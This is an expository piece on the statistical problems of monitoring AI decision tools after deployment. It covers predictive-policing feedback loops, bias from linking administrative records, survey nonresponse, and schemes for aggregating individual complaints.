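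A more basic limitation for monitoring AI is that the method needs several decision-makers, some more lenient than others, and a model with one cut-off counts as only one. The monitor might be able to use differences in leniency between staff who can override the model, or a past change in the cut-off if the applicants stayed similar. Otherwise, someone has to create the missing outcomes, for instance by approving a few randomly chosen applicants below the cut-off.

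### When treatment prevents the predicted event

A hospital may record an outcome for every patient, but that outcome can reflect how staff responded to the prediction. Suppose an AI tool warns that 1,000 patients are about to deteriorate, and 300 of them would do so without treatment. Staff respond to the alerts and prevent 200 of those cases, so 100 patients deteriorate. Comparing the alerts with the recorded outcomes gives 100 correct alerts and 900 false ones, a precision of 10%, though 30% of the alerts were correct.

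The tool also appears to miss a larger share of patients than it does. If another 100 patients deteriorate without an alert, the log shows that the tool caught 100 of 200 cases (50%). Without treatment there would have been 400 cases, of which the tool caught 300 (75%). If staff improved and prevented 270 cases instead of 200, the measured precision would fall to 3%, and the tool would seem to be failing when the hospital was getting more benefit from it.

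Comparisons between wards would have the same problem. A short-staffed ward that ignored every alert would record the full 30%, so the alerts would look most accurate where they did the least good. Retraining on these outcomes could also make the tool worse, because it would learn to treat the warning signs as mostly harmless.

Recording which patients received treatment helps but doesn't solve the problem. Staff may be more likely to dismiss alerts about patients who look well, so untreated patients are not a fair comparison for treated ones. Comparing against outcomes from before the hospital switched the alerts on avoids this bias, provided the hospital's patients and the rest of their care have not changed much since.

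After a cardiac arrest, doctors may withdraw life support from comatose patients who they think will not regain consciousness. Those patients die, and nobody learns whether they would have recovered. If these deaths were recorded as failures to recover, a pessimistic prediction that influenced the doctors would count as correct even if the patient would have recovered with continued life support.

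*Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) studies this problem and warns that one dataset can support several models that perform equally well on the usual measures. These models could still make different predictions for patients whose outcomes are unknown, and a monitor couldn't choose between them by measuring their accuracy on those patients.

A follow-on study of neurological prognosis, *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), uses standard measures to evaluate models on patients whose outcomes are certain. For the others, it relies on experts' judgements of what would have happened if life support had continued, which it acknowledges are imperfect. This is better than treating the deaths as evidence, but the experts may share the beliefs that led to the withdrawal of life support. Agreement with them would then show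 that the model had learned current medical opinion, which might be too pessimistic.

### When attention creates the record

A lender's records at least show which outcomes are missing. In a police database, a crime that nobody discovered or reported looks the same as no crime. If a model sends officers to places with many recorded crimes, they will probably find more crime there, and the database will seem to confirm the model's predictions. The same can happen in benefit reviews, because when a model selects which claims staff check, all the errors they find will be in those claims.

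Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested the policing version of this problem in *To predict and serve?* (2016). To estimate drug crime in Oakland, California, without relying on police data, they combined a synthetic population matching the city's demographics with the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health. The results suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city. But in the police data for 2010, two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas outside them.

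Lum and Isaac then ran a published algorithm from PredPol, a large vendor of predictive policing systems, on Oakland's drug-crime records. For each day of 2011, the algorithm used earlier records to choose which parts of the city would get extra police attention. Black residents would have been targeted at about twice the rate of white residents, and residents of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about the same in all three groups.

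To study feedback, they simulated the year again and added 20% to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent police. These extra crimes went into the data for later predictions, and the algorithm increasingly predicted that crime would be concentrated in the places it had already chosen. The 20% was an assumption, so the simulation shows how a feedback loop could develop but not how fast one develops in a real city. The Markup (2021) pointed out that the study also did not use any predictions that PredPol had actually supplied to police.

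Critics objected that PredPol does not predict drug crime, that it uses crime reports rather than arrests, and that people may use drugs away from home. Lum and Isaac responded in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG). They had chosen drug crime because an independent survey was available for comparison. Their Oakland data included incidents that did not lead to an arrest. About 65% of the incidents concerned possession, which they thought was likely to happen near home. They also argued that feedback does not depend on the survey estimates being right, since extra patrols could make even representative data unrepresentative.

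Ensign and colleagues, in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), showed mathematically how this can happen. Suppose a patrol has a 55% chance of finding a crime in one neighbourhood and a 45% chance in another. With equal patrols, 55% of the discoveries come from the first neighbourhood. If it then gets 55% of the patrols, it supplies 60% of the discoveries, and if it gets 60%, it supplies 65%. In their model, police eventually go only to the neighbourhood with more crime, even if the difference is small. Including resident-reported crimes in the data reduces the error but does not remove it.

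Residents' reports can introduce their own bias, because victims in some areas are less likely to call the police. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation of Bogotá that used only victims' reports. The models predicted too few hotspots in districts where people rarely reported crimes.

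The main field evidence in PredPol's favour is a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler analysed the arrests in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* Each day, officers received a map of 20 small target areas chosen by either the algorithm or a human analyst, with the choice between the two made at random. The racial mix of people arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. Arrests in the target areas were roughly twice as high on algorithm days, but recorded crime there was also higher, so arrests per crime were similar in two divisions and lower in the third.

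Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol, but the trial is useful evidence that the algorithm did not change the racial mix of arrests much in the short term. It is less informative about the bias that concerned Lum and Isaac, because the analysts also had access to police information, and any bias that affected both sets of maps equally would not show up in the comparison. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show whether arrests are biased in general. They also say that pessimism may be justified if a system uses data on arrests or on crimes that police have more discretion to pursue.

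In a 300-day simulation of Baltimore, Semsar and colleagues compared PredPol's method with ordinary hot-spot policing, which sends officers to places with a lot of past crime. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting a given crime there, and in half of the eight scenarios residents also reported 40% of crimes. Both approaches produced feedback. PredPol's method detected the largest share of crime in seven scenarios and had the smallest average racial gap in police presence in five. They conclude that PredPol's bias grew faster, though the racial gap in police presence changed fastest in five scenarios under the hot-spot method that used only one month of data. In some scenarios, the bias led to extra policing of White neighbourhoods.

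The direction of the bias therefore depends on the city and the data, and replacing the AI with a simpler method may not remove it. But the Baltimore simulation used recorded crimes to measure true crime. If police had overlooked crime in some neighbourhoods, the simulation would have counted sending few officers there as accurate.

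## Linking decision logs to later outcomes

A decision log usually ends at the decision. It may show that an AI tool advised a hospital to send a patient home, but not whether the patient returned within a week. To find out, a monitor can join the log to records that other organisations keep, such as hospital admissions, benefit payments, employment data, court files or death registrations. Joining records about the same person from different datasets is called record linkage. Harron, Dibben and colleagues (2017), in *Challenges in administrative data linkage for research*, explain that linkage has become more attractive as traditional studies have faced high costs and low response rates. Most research on linkage errors concerns health records, not AI decision logs, but a monitor would use the same methods and have the same problems.

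### How linkage works

Linking records is easy in Scandinavia, where each resident has one personal number that hospitals, courts, schools and the tax authorities use. Many other countries have no such number. In the UK, the tax and benefits departments use a person's National Insurance number, while the health service in England uses an NHS number. A monitor checking whether people became ill after losing a benefit may therefore have to match their records by name, date of birth, sex and postcode. Different people can share some of these details, and a person's name or postcode can change.

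One approach is to use exact rules. Hagger-Johnson, Harron and colleagues (2015), in *Data linkage errors in hospital administrative data when applying a pseudonymisation algorithm*, set out the rules that England's health service used to join a patient's hospital records. Sex and date of birth had to agree, along with one of the following:

- the NHS number
- the postcode and the hospital's own patient number
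- the postcode alone, unless the NHS numbers conflicted or the postcode belonged to a communal address

Strangers rarely agree on all of this by chance, but a single typing error can keep one person's records apart.

The other approach is to score each pair of records. An identifier's score depends on two probabilities: $m$, the chance that it agrees when the records belong to the same person, and $u$, the chance that it agrees when they belong to different people. Agreement adds $\log_2(m/u)$ points, and disagreement adds $\log_2\big((1-m)/(1-u)\big)$, which is normally negative. Each extra point doubles the strength of the evidence for a match. The probabilities in this table are invented.

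| Identifier | Agrees if same person ($m$) | Agrees if different people ($u$) | Points if it agrees | Points if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 95% | 50% | +0.9 | −3.3 |
| Date of birth | 98% | 1 in 20,000 | +14.3 | −5.6 |
| Postcode | 70% | 1 in 10,000 | +12.8 | −1.7 |

Two records that agree on everything score 28. If the person has moved house, the score falls to about 13, and an analyst who accepts only pairs above 20 would miss the match. Lowering the threshold to 13 would also let in false matches, because in a register of 10 million people, about 250 strangers would share the person's sex and date of birth and get the same score. Analysts often set two thresholds and check the pairs that score between them by hand.

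### When a missing link looks like good news

A missed match occurs when the monitor fails to join two records of the same person. A false match joins records of different people, as when Telangana's system linked Syed Ali to another man's car. Missed matches are especially misleading when the monitor counts an event only if it finds a link. A death register contains only people who have died, so a patient with no link to it might be alive, or might be in it under a different date of birth. The monitor would normally count the patient as alive in either case.

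Suppose an AI tool decides which patients can leave hospital early. In each of two groups of 1,000 patients, 100 are readmitted within a month, a rate of 10%. The linkage misses 2% of the readmissions in the first group and 10% in the second, so the measured rates are 9.8% and 9.0%, and the second group appears to fare better. Its true rate would have to reach 10.9% before the two groups looked equal.

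The earlier covariance formula assumes that recorded outcomes are correct, so it does not cover this error, in which patients stay in the data with the wrong outcome. If the event were a good one, such as finding a job, the same missed matches would make the worse-linked group look worse off than it was.

Hagger-Johnson and colleagues measured how often the English hospital rules failed by applying them to 166,406 admissions of children and teenagers to 33 intensive care units in England, Scotland and Wales between 2004 and 2014. They checked the results against the units' audit database, whose staff had also matched on names and reviewed doubtful pairs by hand. The rules missed 4.1% of the 88,596 true matches and produced false matches in 0.2% of the 77,810 cases with no true match. As a result, 51.2% of admissions appeared to involve a returning patient, when the true figure was 53.2%,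 a relative underestimate of 3.8%.

The odds of a missed match were 3.6 times as high for Black patients as for white patients, 2.4 times as high for patients in the "other" ethnic group and 1.35 times as high for Asian patients. The odds of a false match were three to four times as high in all three groups. But patients from the most deprived areas had somewhat lower odds of a missed match than those from the least deprived. Intensive care staff record identifiers carefully, so the matching rules may make more errors on ordinary hospital data.

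A monitor can't assume that the same groups will be affected elsewhere. Harron, Hagger-Johnson and colleagues (2017), in *Utilising identifier error variation in linkage of large administrative data sources*, compared 30,000 English hospital records with the national register of NHS patients and found that errors in sex, date of birth and postcode were least common for Asian patients. In their simulations, ordinary match scores made a true readmission rate of 8.8% appear to be between 6.9% and 7.4%. Calculating the scores separately by age, sex and ethnic group brought the estimate to 8.7% or 8.8%, but this required records whose true matches were already known.

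Randall, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Sociodemographic differences in linkage error*, found similar inconsistency in four Australian datasets with a total of about 32 million hospital and emergency records. They ran the same scoring method within each dataset and compared the results with links that specialist units had already made and checked. Accuracy was about one percentage point lower for people born since 1980 than for those born before 1950. In three datasets, the method missed more true matches in remote areas. In Western Australia's hospital data, for example, it found 89.6% of them in remote areas and 96.3% in major cities. Poorer people had worse linkage in that dataset but better linkage in the New South Wales hospital data.

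These errors had little effect on the number of hospital visits per person. The largest change was in remote Western Australia, where the annual rate rose from 0.48 to 0.52. This is only partly reassuring, because the errors can offset each other. A missed match splits one patient into two and lowers the rate, while a false match merges two patients and raises it.

Linkage errors can also reverse a finding. Randall and colleagues describe earlier research that linked men with and without HIV to hospital records. The research first found that HIV-positive men were hospitalised at 0.46 times the rate of the general population. After the researchers improved the linkage, the figure was 1.45.

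### A linkage whose errors mattered little

*Impact of matching error on linked mortality outcome in a data linkage* (Jewell, Broadbent and colleagues, 2020) compared the results of a search of national death records with what a mental health trust in south London already knew about which of its patients had died. The national linkage service first looked for the trust's 265,300 patients in the register of NHS patients and matched 93.7% of them. It then searched for death records only for the matched patients. After adjustment for other differences, Black patients had 30% lower odds of being matched than white patients, and Asian patients had 22% lower odds.

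However, the results for mortality hardly changed. Patients with a schizophrenia diagnosis had 1.08 times the odds of death in the trust's own records and 1.05 times in the linked data. The second figure was not statistically significant, but it differed little from the first. *National administrative record linkage between specialist community drug and alcohol treatment data* reports a similar result for 268,251 adults in England. The linkage to hospital records missed about 17% of true matches and worked better for women and white people, but correcting for this made little difference to which patients appeared to have long hospital stays.

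The London result depended on the order of the two steps. Nearly every patient should be in the NHS register, so the researchers knew who had failed to match and did not have to count them as alive. The trust knew of 30,173 deaths, or 11.4% of its patients. The linked data had 28,161, which was 11.3% of matched patients but 10.6% of all patients. Based on the published counts, a monitor who counted every unmatched patient as alive would have undercounted deaths by 6% among white patients and 10% among Black patients.

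Some of that shortfall had causes other than matching errors. Some deaths take months to register, and the unmatched group included patients who had opted out of secondary uses of their data. Jewell and colleagues also did not measure false matches. Still, the comparison suggests that monitors should match people to a general population register, where one exists, before looking for the event.

### How false matches blur an effect

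False matches give some people a stranger's outcome, which usually makes groups look more alike. Suppose an AI tool delays treatment for some patients, and 20% of them later need emergency care, compared with 10% of similar patients whose treatment it did not delay. If a fifth of the links in each group are false, and 15% of the strangers needed emergency care, the measured rates would be 19% and 11%, a difference of 8 points instead of 10.

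The obvious response is to accept only near-certain links, but this can make the estimate worse. Robach, Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Record Linkage*, separate the error into two parts. If $\hat{\tau}$ is the average estimate, $\tau_S$ the true effect in the linked sample and $\tau_A$ the true effect in the whole group of interest, then:

$$\hat{\tau} - \tau_A = \underbrace{(\hat{\tau} - \tau_S)}_{\text{attenuation bias}} + \underbrace{(\tau_S - \tau_A)}_{\text{sampling bias}}$$

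False matches cause attenuation bias. Under the paper's assumptions, the average estimate is $\tau_S$ times the share of links that are correct. In the example above, this gives 10 × 0.8, or 8 points. Missed matches cause sampling bias, because the effect may be different in people who are easy to link.

Suppose a tool reduces emergency admissions by 6 percentage points overall. With a loose threshold for linking records, the true effect in the linked sample is 5 points and 20% of links are false, so the estimate is 4 points. With a strict threshold, only 2% of links are false, but the true effect in the linked sample is just 3 points, so the estimate falls to 2.9. The strict threshold removes nearly all of the attenuation bias but produces an estimate further from the overall effect.

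Robach and colleagues found an even larger error of this kind in data from a US study of women's health. They linked two files that had 1,194 women in common and estimated how starting physical activity affected a hormone. The true links gave an effect of about −18. A moderately strict threshold kept about 500 links, a tenth of them false, and the best methods came within about 6 units of the true-link estimate on average. A stricter threshold gave an effect of about +15, which has the wrong sign. For hip bone density, which physical activity did not affect, the estimates were mostly near zero.

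Women with unusual combinations of details were more likely to be linked under the strict threshold, because common combinations could belong to several people. Robach and colleagues give the example of white women aged 30 to 35, who might be too numerous to link with confidence. Linkage can therefore miss people with common details as well as people with incomplete records. Statistical adjustment can correct some of this sampling bias if the linked sample still includes enough people of each kind, but it doesn't remove the effect of false matches.

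The simple shrinkage formula also depends on which file holds which data. Slawski (2025), in *Causal Secondary Analysis of Linked Data in the Presence of Mismatch Error*, derives it for random false matches when one file has both the treatment and people's characteristics, and the other has only the outcome. A detailed decision log joined to a death register would fit. If a vendor's log contained only the decisions, and people's ages and illnesses came from the hospital's outcome file, the bias would depend on how those characteristics were related to the decision and the outcome, so the monitor could not assume that the true effect was larger than the estimate.

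### People with no record to find

Better matching does not help if the other dataset has no record of the person, which can happen when someone moves. The death data in the London linkage cover only deaths registered in England and Wales, so a patient who returned to another country and died there would usually appear to be alive. Randall and colleagues mention a similar problem in a linkage between a survey and a maternity register, where most of the unmatched people had moved out of the register's area.

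Insurance records have gaps too. Randall and colleagues also describe a US linkage between a surgical register and Medicare claims, in which unmatched patients were more likely to lack Medicare coverage than to have claims the linkage had missed. If an AI tool had overlooked complications in uninsured patients, a search of insurance claims would not reveal it.

Employment records that omit informal work could overstate the harm of some decisions and understate the benefit of others. Suppose an algorithm refuses someone unemployment benefit and they start cleaning houses for cash. Their employment records would show no job, so the refusal might look more harmful than it was. If an AI job-matching service found them the same work, the records would omit that benefit too. Even a perfect national identity number would not solve this, because the employer never filed a record to link.

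Linkage can lose many people even in countries with good records. *Understanding the quality of ethnicity data recorded in health-related administrative data sources* describes a linkage that matched 95.75% of people in the 2021 census of England and Wales to the NHS patient register. After further exclusions, such as people who had not answered the census question on ethnicity, the study covered 90.8% of England's population. *Development of an algorithm for ethnicity recording in cohorts* found that only 82% of 54 million patients in British family doctors' records were eligible for linkage to hospital data. A monitor should check which population a match rate covers, because a 99% rate among eligible patients could still leave out about a fifth of those affected.

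### Checking the links

Analysts can check linkage quality by comparing the people who linked with those who did not. Harron, Doidge and colleagues (2017) warn in *A guide to evaluating linkage quality for the analysis of linked data* that this works only if everyone in at least one of the files should have a link. The comparison would not work for a direct linkage to a death register, because people who have died should differ from people who have not. It is useful for a population register, although some unmatched people may have opted out, as in London.

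A more direct test uses a reference standard, a subset of records whose true matches are known. Harron and colleagues tested a linkage between mothers' and babies' hospital records on 72,817 births for which they had better identifiers. The linkage found 98.7% of the true links, and 0.9% of the links it made were false. Errors were rare overall but more common for premature babies and babies from ethnic minorities. The baby's gestational age was missing from 80% of the records that failed to link, compared with 12% of those that linked correctly.

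People with good identifiers may also be easier to link in other ways, so a reference standard based on their records could, without adjustment, make a linkage look better than it is for everyone else. In *Enhancing integration of administrative databases in South Africa's HIV program*, Lauren, Gareta and colleagues (2024) had national identity numbers for only 10% of records. Those records were not representative, so the team had to adjust its error rates.

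Reviewing pairs by hand avoids the need for an identity number but does not supply missing group labels. Barboi, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories*, used 62,000 hand-reviewed pairs from four Indiana data sources. They could measure accuracy for a racial group only where both records gave the same race, and two of the sources, including the death file, did not record race at all. Accuracy varied most among pairs with missing or conflicting details, and the comparison excluded many of these. Linking to another data source can sometimes supply the missing labels. *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information* joined US health records to Census Bureau data and found that race or ethnicity was missing from the health records of Asian, Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients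 much more often than from those of other groups.

Analysts can also repeat the analysis with several match thresholds. If the result changes sign, as it did for the hormone in the women's health study, the linkage is probably not good enough to support a conclusion. A stable result is weaker evidence about the linkage, because false and missed matches can push the result in opposite directions. Sometimes no threshold works well. *Impact of linkage quality on inferences drawn from analyses using data* tested an automated linkage on 405 people with HIV in rural Tanzania whose true links were known. Even at a low threshold, the automated linkage correctly linked only 233 of them, and about a third of the links it made were wrong.

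Choosing a single set of links also hides how uncertain some of them are. *Analysis of Linked Files* (Kamat and Gutman, 2024) reviews methods that treat the true links as missing data. One option is to generate many plausible sets of links, analyse each and combine the results, so that uncertainty about which records belong to the same person widens the final margin of error.

A monitor may not be able to run any of these checks alone. To protect privacy, the organisation that joins the records often removes names and other identifiers before passing on the data. Harron and colleagues recommend that this organisation provide the score or rule behind each match and a description of the unlinked records. Without that information, an analyst who finds no death record for someone cannot tell how likely the person is to be alive.

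## Surveys of the people affected

Record linkage finds only what some institution wrote down, but researchers can use surveys to ask people directly. Stein and colleagues name surveys of affected populations as one source of information about AI's impacts. An interviewer could ask someone who lost a benefit whether they skipped meals, borrowed from relatives or started cleaning houses for cash. Surveys can also pick up good effects that no institution records, such as a chatbot helping someone understand a letter from a hospital. Because surveys also include people who weren't harmed, researchers can use them to estimate the rate of harm as well as collect cases.

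These advantages depend on who answers. A survey misses people who aren't on the list it samples from, can't be reached or refuse to take part. Others take part but can't report the harm because they don't know that an AI system decided their case.

### Missing from the list, not reached, or unwilling

A survey draws its sample from a list called the sampling frame, and nobody outside the frame can take part. In 2021 the US Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey contacted people by text message and email, so its frame contained only households with a mobile number or email address on file, or about 81% of those on the Bureau's address list. The COVID-19 survey that researchers ran through Facebook could reach only the site's active users. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) reports that these users made up 87%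 of adults in the United States but only 40% in India, where 76% of the users were men.

Sampling from a list of home addresses reaches more people, but it usually misses those in prisons or care homes and those sleeping rough. A monitor studying a benefits algorithm could sample from the decision log instead, which would include people whose payments had stopped. The log would still omit anyone the rules had discouraged from applying.

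The UK's Labour Force Survey, which produces the official unemployment rate, is well funded but still loses many of the households it samples. It interviews each household up to five times, three months apart. In January to March 2026, interviewers in Great Britain failed to contact 24.4% of the households due for a first interview, according to the Office for National Statistics. Across all five rounds, 44.7% of eligible households refused outright.

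These figures don't fully separate households that refused from those that couldn't be reached. Another 10.2% of households counted as refusals to headquarters. Until December 2025, that category included households that had given no interview in two consecutive rounds, whatever the reason, so some of them may have been people who were never at home.

Households also drop out between interviews. People in households of six or more made up 4.2% of those who answered the first interview in early 2025, but 1.4% of those who answered all five. People in their twenties and unemployed people were also more likely to leave. Even those who stay may skip questions. About 85% of people in higher managerial and professional jobs answered the income question, compared with 77% in routine jobs.

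*CPS Response Rates*, from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, lists privacy concerns among the main reasons for nonresponse to the Current Population Survey, along with difficulty making contact and people being unavailable. In a survey about government AI, privacy concerns could leave answers missing not at random, since someone who lost a pension because of a wrong entry in a state database has an obvious reason not to give the state more data.

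### People who do not know that AI was involved

*How do people feel about AI?* (2025), by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, reports a survey of 3,513 UK residents in late 2024. Two thirds said they had encountered some harm from AI at least a few times, most often false information, financial fraud or deepfakes, which people can see for themselves. About nine in ten had heard of police using facial recognition, but only 18% had heard of AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits. Large majorities thought AI was useful for tasks such as assessing cancer risk, but this is an opinion about the technology, and most of those who hold it will not know whether AI has ever read one of their own scans.

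The sample was better than most because it came from a panel that the National Centre for Social Research recruits at random, and the institutes included extra people with low incomes or few digital skills. But the panel's members come from earlier interviews with private households, so prisoners, homeless people and people who couldn't manage an interview in English had little chance of being included.

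Suppose an AI system had wrongly refused benefits to 100 of 1,000 respondents, and 18 of the 100 knew that such systems existed. If the survey asked respondents whether AI had ever treated them unfairly, at most about 18 would have a reason to say yes, a rate of 1.8% instead of 10%. People can also make the opposite mistake and blame an algorithm for a clerk's decision.

A better survey would ask people what happened, for example whether a payment stopped and whether they thought this was wrong. With the respondent's consent, the monitor could then check the decision log to see whether AI was involved. This brings back the matching errors of record linkage, but respondents don't need to know how an office reached its decision.

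Many surveys also let one member of a household answer for another. In the LFS, 36.6% of responses in early 2026 came from such a proxy. The share was 43% for unemployed people, and it was higher for people from ethnic minorities (42.8%) than for white people (35.6%). A mother answering for her son probably knows whether he has a job, but she is less likely to know whether screening software rejected his applications, and he may not know either.

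### Why the response rate does not reveal the bias

The covariance formula implies that a survey with a low response rate can still be accurate if the people who answer resemble those who don't. The response rate only limits how large the error can be. If 70% of people answer truthfully and 10% of them report a harm, the true rate must be between 7% and 37%. If only 25% answer, under the same assumptions, the true rate could be anywhere from 2.5% to 77.5%.

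The main evidence on how often nonresponse biases survey results is a meta-analysis by Robert Groves and Emilia Peytcheva, *The Impact of Nonresponse Rates on Nonresponse Bias* (2008). They collected 59 studies that had some information about the people who did not respond, for example from administrative records. These studies gave 959 estimates of bias. A survey's response rate explained little of the variation in bias, which differed more between questions in the same survey than between surveys.

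Many statisticians now accept this. *Issues Facing the Field* (2008) says that nonresponse rates are poor indicators of error and that survey researchers and the public had, unfortunately, learned to treat them as a measure of quality. BLS likewise states that response rates "don't relate well to nonresponse bias". For example, response to the Current Population Survey (CPS), the source of the US unemployment rate, fell sharply when the pandemic began. According to *Federal Statistics* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, Census Bureau staff found that this had no meaningful effect on the estimated unemployment rate, and a study by BLS staff found much the same.

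This defence of surveys with low response rates is sound in general but weaker for surveys of AI harm. The meta-analysis covers research from before 2008, when few serious surveys had response rates as low as some do now. And bias should be largest when the reason for not answering is connected to the question. Distrust of officials, one reason people don't answer, probably has little to do with whether someone has a job, but it may have a lot to do with whether a government system has treated them badly.

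### Vaccination surveys as a test

Researchers can rarely check a survey against the true figure. They could for COVID-19 vaccination, because health authorities counted the doses while dozens of surveys asked people whether they had received one. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, by Valerie Bradley and colleagues, compared three American surveys with the official count of adults who had received a first dose. Yang and colleagues did the same for two surveys in India. The table gives the American errors for mid-May 2021 and the average Indian errors for May to September 2021.

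| Survey | How it reached people | Typical number of responses | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Facebook | Invitation on Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 |
| US, Household Pulse | Text message or email | 75,000 a wave | 14 |
| US, Axios-Ipsos | Online panel recruited by post | 1,000 a wave | 4 |
| India, Facebook | Invitation on Facebook | 25,000 a week | 37 |
| India, CVoter | Telephone | 2,700 a week | 14 |

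In both countries the smallest survey was the most accurate. By Meng's measure of effective sample size, the Indian Facebook survey was typically only as accurate as a random sample of two people. But small size did not guarantee accuracy. Two of three other small or medium-sized American surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked also missed the official figure.

In this case, the American surveys with higher response rates were also more accurate. About 1% of people invited through Facebook took part, compared with 6–8% for Household Pulse and 50% for Axios-Ipsos. However, the 50% counts only people who had already agreed to join the panel. The surveys also differed in their sampling frames. Ipsos recruited from a list of postal addresses and gave tablets and internet access to members who had none at home. Only 21 of the 995 people in one wave came from this offline group, but leaving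 them out raised the estimated vaccination rate by half a percentage point, moving it further from the true rate.

Weighting did not fix the worst errors. The American Facebook survey did not weight by education, and people without a college degree remained underrepresented by nearly 20 points. Household Pulse weighted by education and race but was still off by 14 points. The telephone survey in India closely matched the census on age, sex, education and location, and it was also off by 14 points. A sample can therefore match the population's demographics and still contain too many vaccinated people.

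Bradley and colleagues also tried weighting Axios-Ipsos by age and sex alone, as the Facebook survey mostly did. Axios-Ipsos then overestimated vaccination by 2 points, compared with 11 points for the Facebook survey in the same period. This suggests that careful recruitment mattered more than later adjustment.

The American errors grew between January and May 2021, so the two large surveys overstated both the level of vaccination and its rise. That counts against Reinhart and Tibshirani's argument that the Facebook survey could still measure change. But Yang and colleagues give the argument some support, as they found that the Facebook data had a larger effective sample size for changes over time, and for differences between men and women, than for the overall rate.

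Many academic surveys in Germany asked about vaccination, which allows a broader test of survey accuracy. In *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data*, von Glasenapp (2025) compared 34 surveys of people aged 18 to 59 with official figures. The median error was 9.8 points, and errors ranged from 10.7 points too low to 17.8 points too high. For people aged 60 and over, the median error across 50 surveys was 6.2 points. For the younger group, random-sample surveys that let people answer in more than one way, such as by phone or online, were the most accurate, with a typical error of 4 points. Weighting the responses generally improved accuracy.

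The German errors changed direction over time. Seven of the eight surveys that began before July 2021 underestimated vaccination among younger adults, and 23 of the 26 later ones overestimated it. A monitor who had measured the error in spring and subtracted it from the autumn results would have made most of the later estimates worse.

Some of these errors may come from people who said they were vaccinated when they weren't, and the official counts also had mistakes. Still, vaccination should be an easy subject for a survey, since people know whether they have had an injection. Questions about AI harm are harder to answer.

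### What official surveys can detect

Governments already run large household surveys that could show whether people are losing their jobs to AI, but many households don't respond. The UK's Labour Force Survey had a response rate of 25.1% in Great Britain in January to March 2026, excluding households whose answers the Office for National Statistics had filled in from an earlier interview. In the US, response to the Current Population Survey fell from 87% in 2015 to 69% in 2025, according to the Government Accountability Office. A government shutdown then led to the cancellation of the October 2025 release (Miller and Pitts, 2026, *More than Missing Data*). In November the response rate was 64%, which Brookings describes as the lowest in recent history.

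BLS maintained in October 2026 that CPS estimates remain reliable. The studies that GAO reviewed support this for the unemployment rate, but none examined bias after 2021, and response rates have fallen since then.

The loss of precision is better documented. Until April 2025, BLS required the survey to be precise enough that a monthly change of 0.2 percentage points in the unemployment rate would be statistically significant, but it now requires only 0.3 points. In a labour force of roughly 170 million, 0.3 points is about 500,000 people, so AI could put several hundred thousand people out of work in a month without a change in the survey that could be reliably distinguished from chance. Losses that continued for a year would be easier to detect, though the unemployment rate would not show that AI had caused them.

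The UK has recovered much of the lost precision in its Labour Force Survey by collecting more responses. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) enlarged the sample, hired interviewers and raised the payment to households from £10 to £50, according to the Economics Observatory. By early 2026 the survey had data on about 80,000 people, up from about 44,000 in mid-2023. Response rates improved less and remain below pre-pandemic levels, as ONS acknowledged in July 2026. The extra interviews narrow the margin of error but do not in themselves reduce bias.

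ONS also warns that estimates for small groups, such as people made redundant and young people who are neither working nor studying, are still volatile. Those two estimates would be among the most useful for detecting early effects of AI. If AI first reduced hiring in a few occupations, or among new graduates, the national rate might barely change, and the figures for the affected group might be too noisy to use.

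### A survey that found a benefit

Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming asked American workers about the benefits of generative AI in *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025). Those who had used it in the previous week said it saved them an average of 5.4% of their working hours, or about two hours in a 40-hour week. Averaged over all workers, including non-users, the saving was 1.4%. No employer's records would have contained this figure, since most people don't log how long a task would have taken without AI.

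The answers came from the Real-Time Population Survey, which recruits people aged 18 to 64 from commercial online panels and weights them to resemble CPS respondents. The survey excludes workers aged 65 and over and anyone who doesn't go online. People who answer online surveys for a reward are probably more comfortable with new software than others of the same age and education, and the weighting would not correct for that.

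If people on the panels were a third more likely to use AI than similar workers elsewhere, the saving across all workers would be about 1.05% instead of 1.4%. The 5.4% saving among AI users would stay the same, unless the panels also attracted people who get more out of AI than other users do. Both figures depend on workers' own guesses about how long their tasks would have taken without AI, and both leave out anyone who had lost a job to AI and had no working hours to save.

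## Complaints and reports from individuals

A monitor that relies on complaints waits for people to come forward, unlike one that runs surveys. This is cheaper, and people may describe problems nobody would have thought to ask about. But the monitor hears only from those who noticed a problem, knew where to report it and thought it worth the effort.

Many organisations deal with complaints only one at a time. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, passes each complaint to the bank or lender concerned, which has to respond. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from studying these complaints together, although academics who did so found worrying patterns. By contrast, staff at the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which two US health agencies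 run, look for side effects that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine. A single report matters mainly as part of such a pattern.

Dai and colleagues propose something similar for AI, which they call aggregated individual reporting. People affected by a specific AI system would report their experiences with it. An administrator would combine the reports over time to work out how the system behaves, and would decide in advance what kinds of findings should lead to action, such as withdrawing an update. As far as Dai and colleagues know, no public scheme of this kind is in mainstream use for AI. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar proposal and adds that such a scheme would have to fit in with existing government infrastructure.

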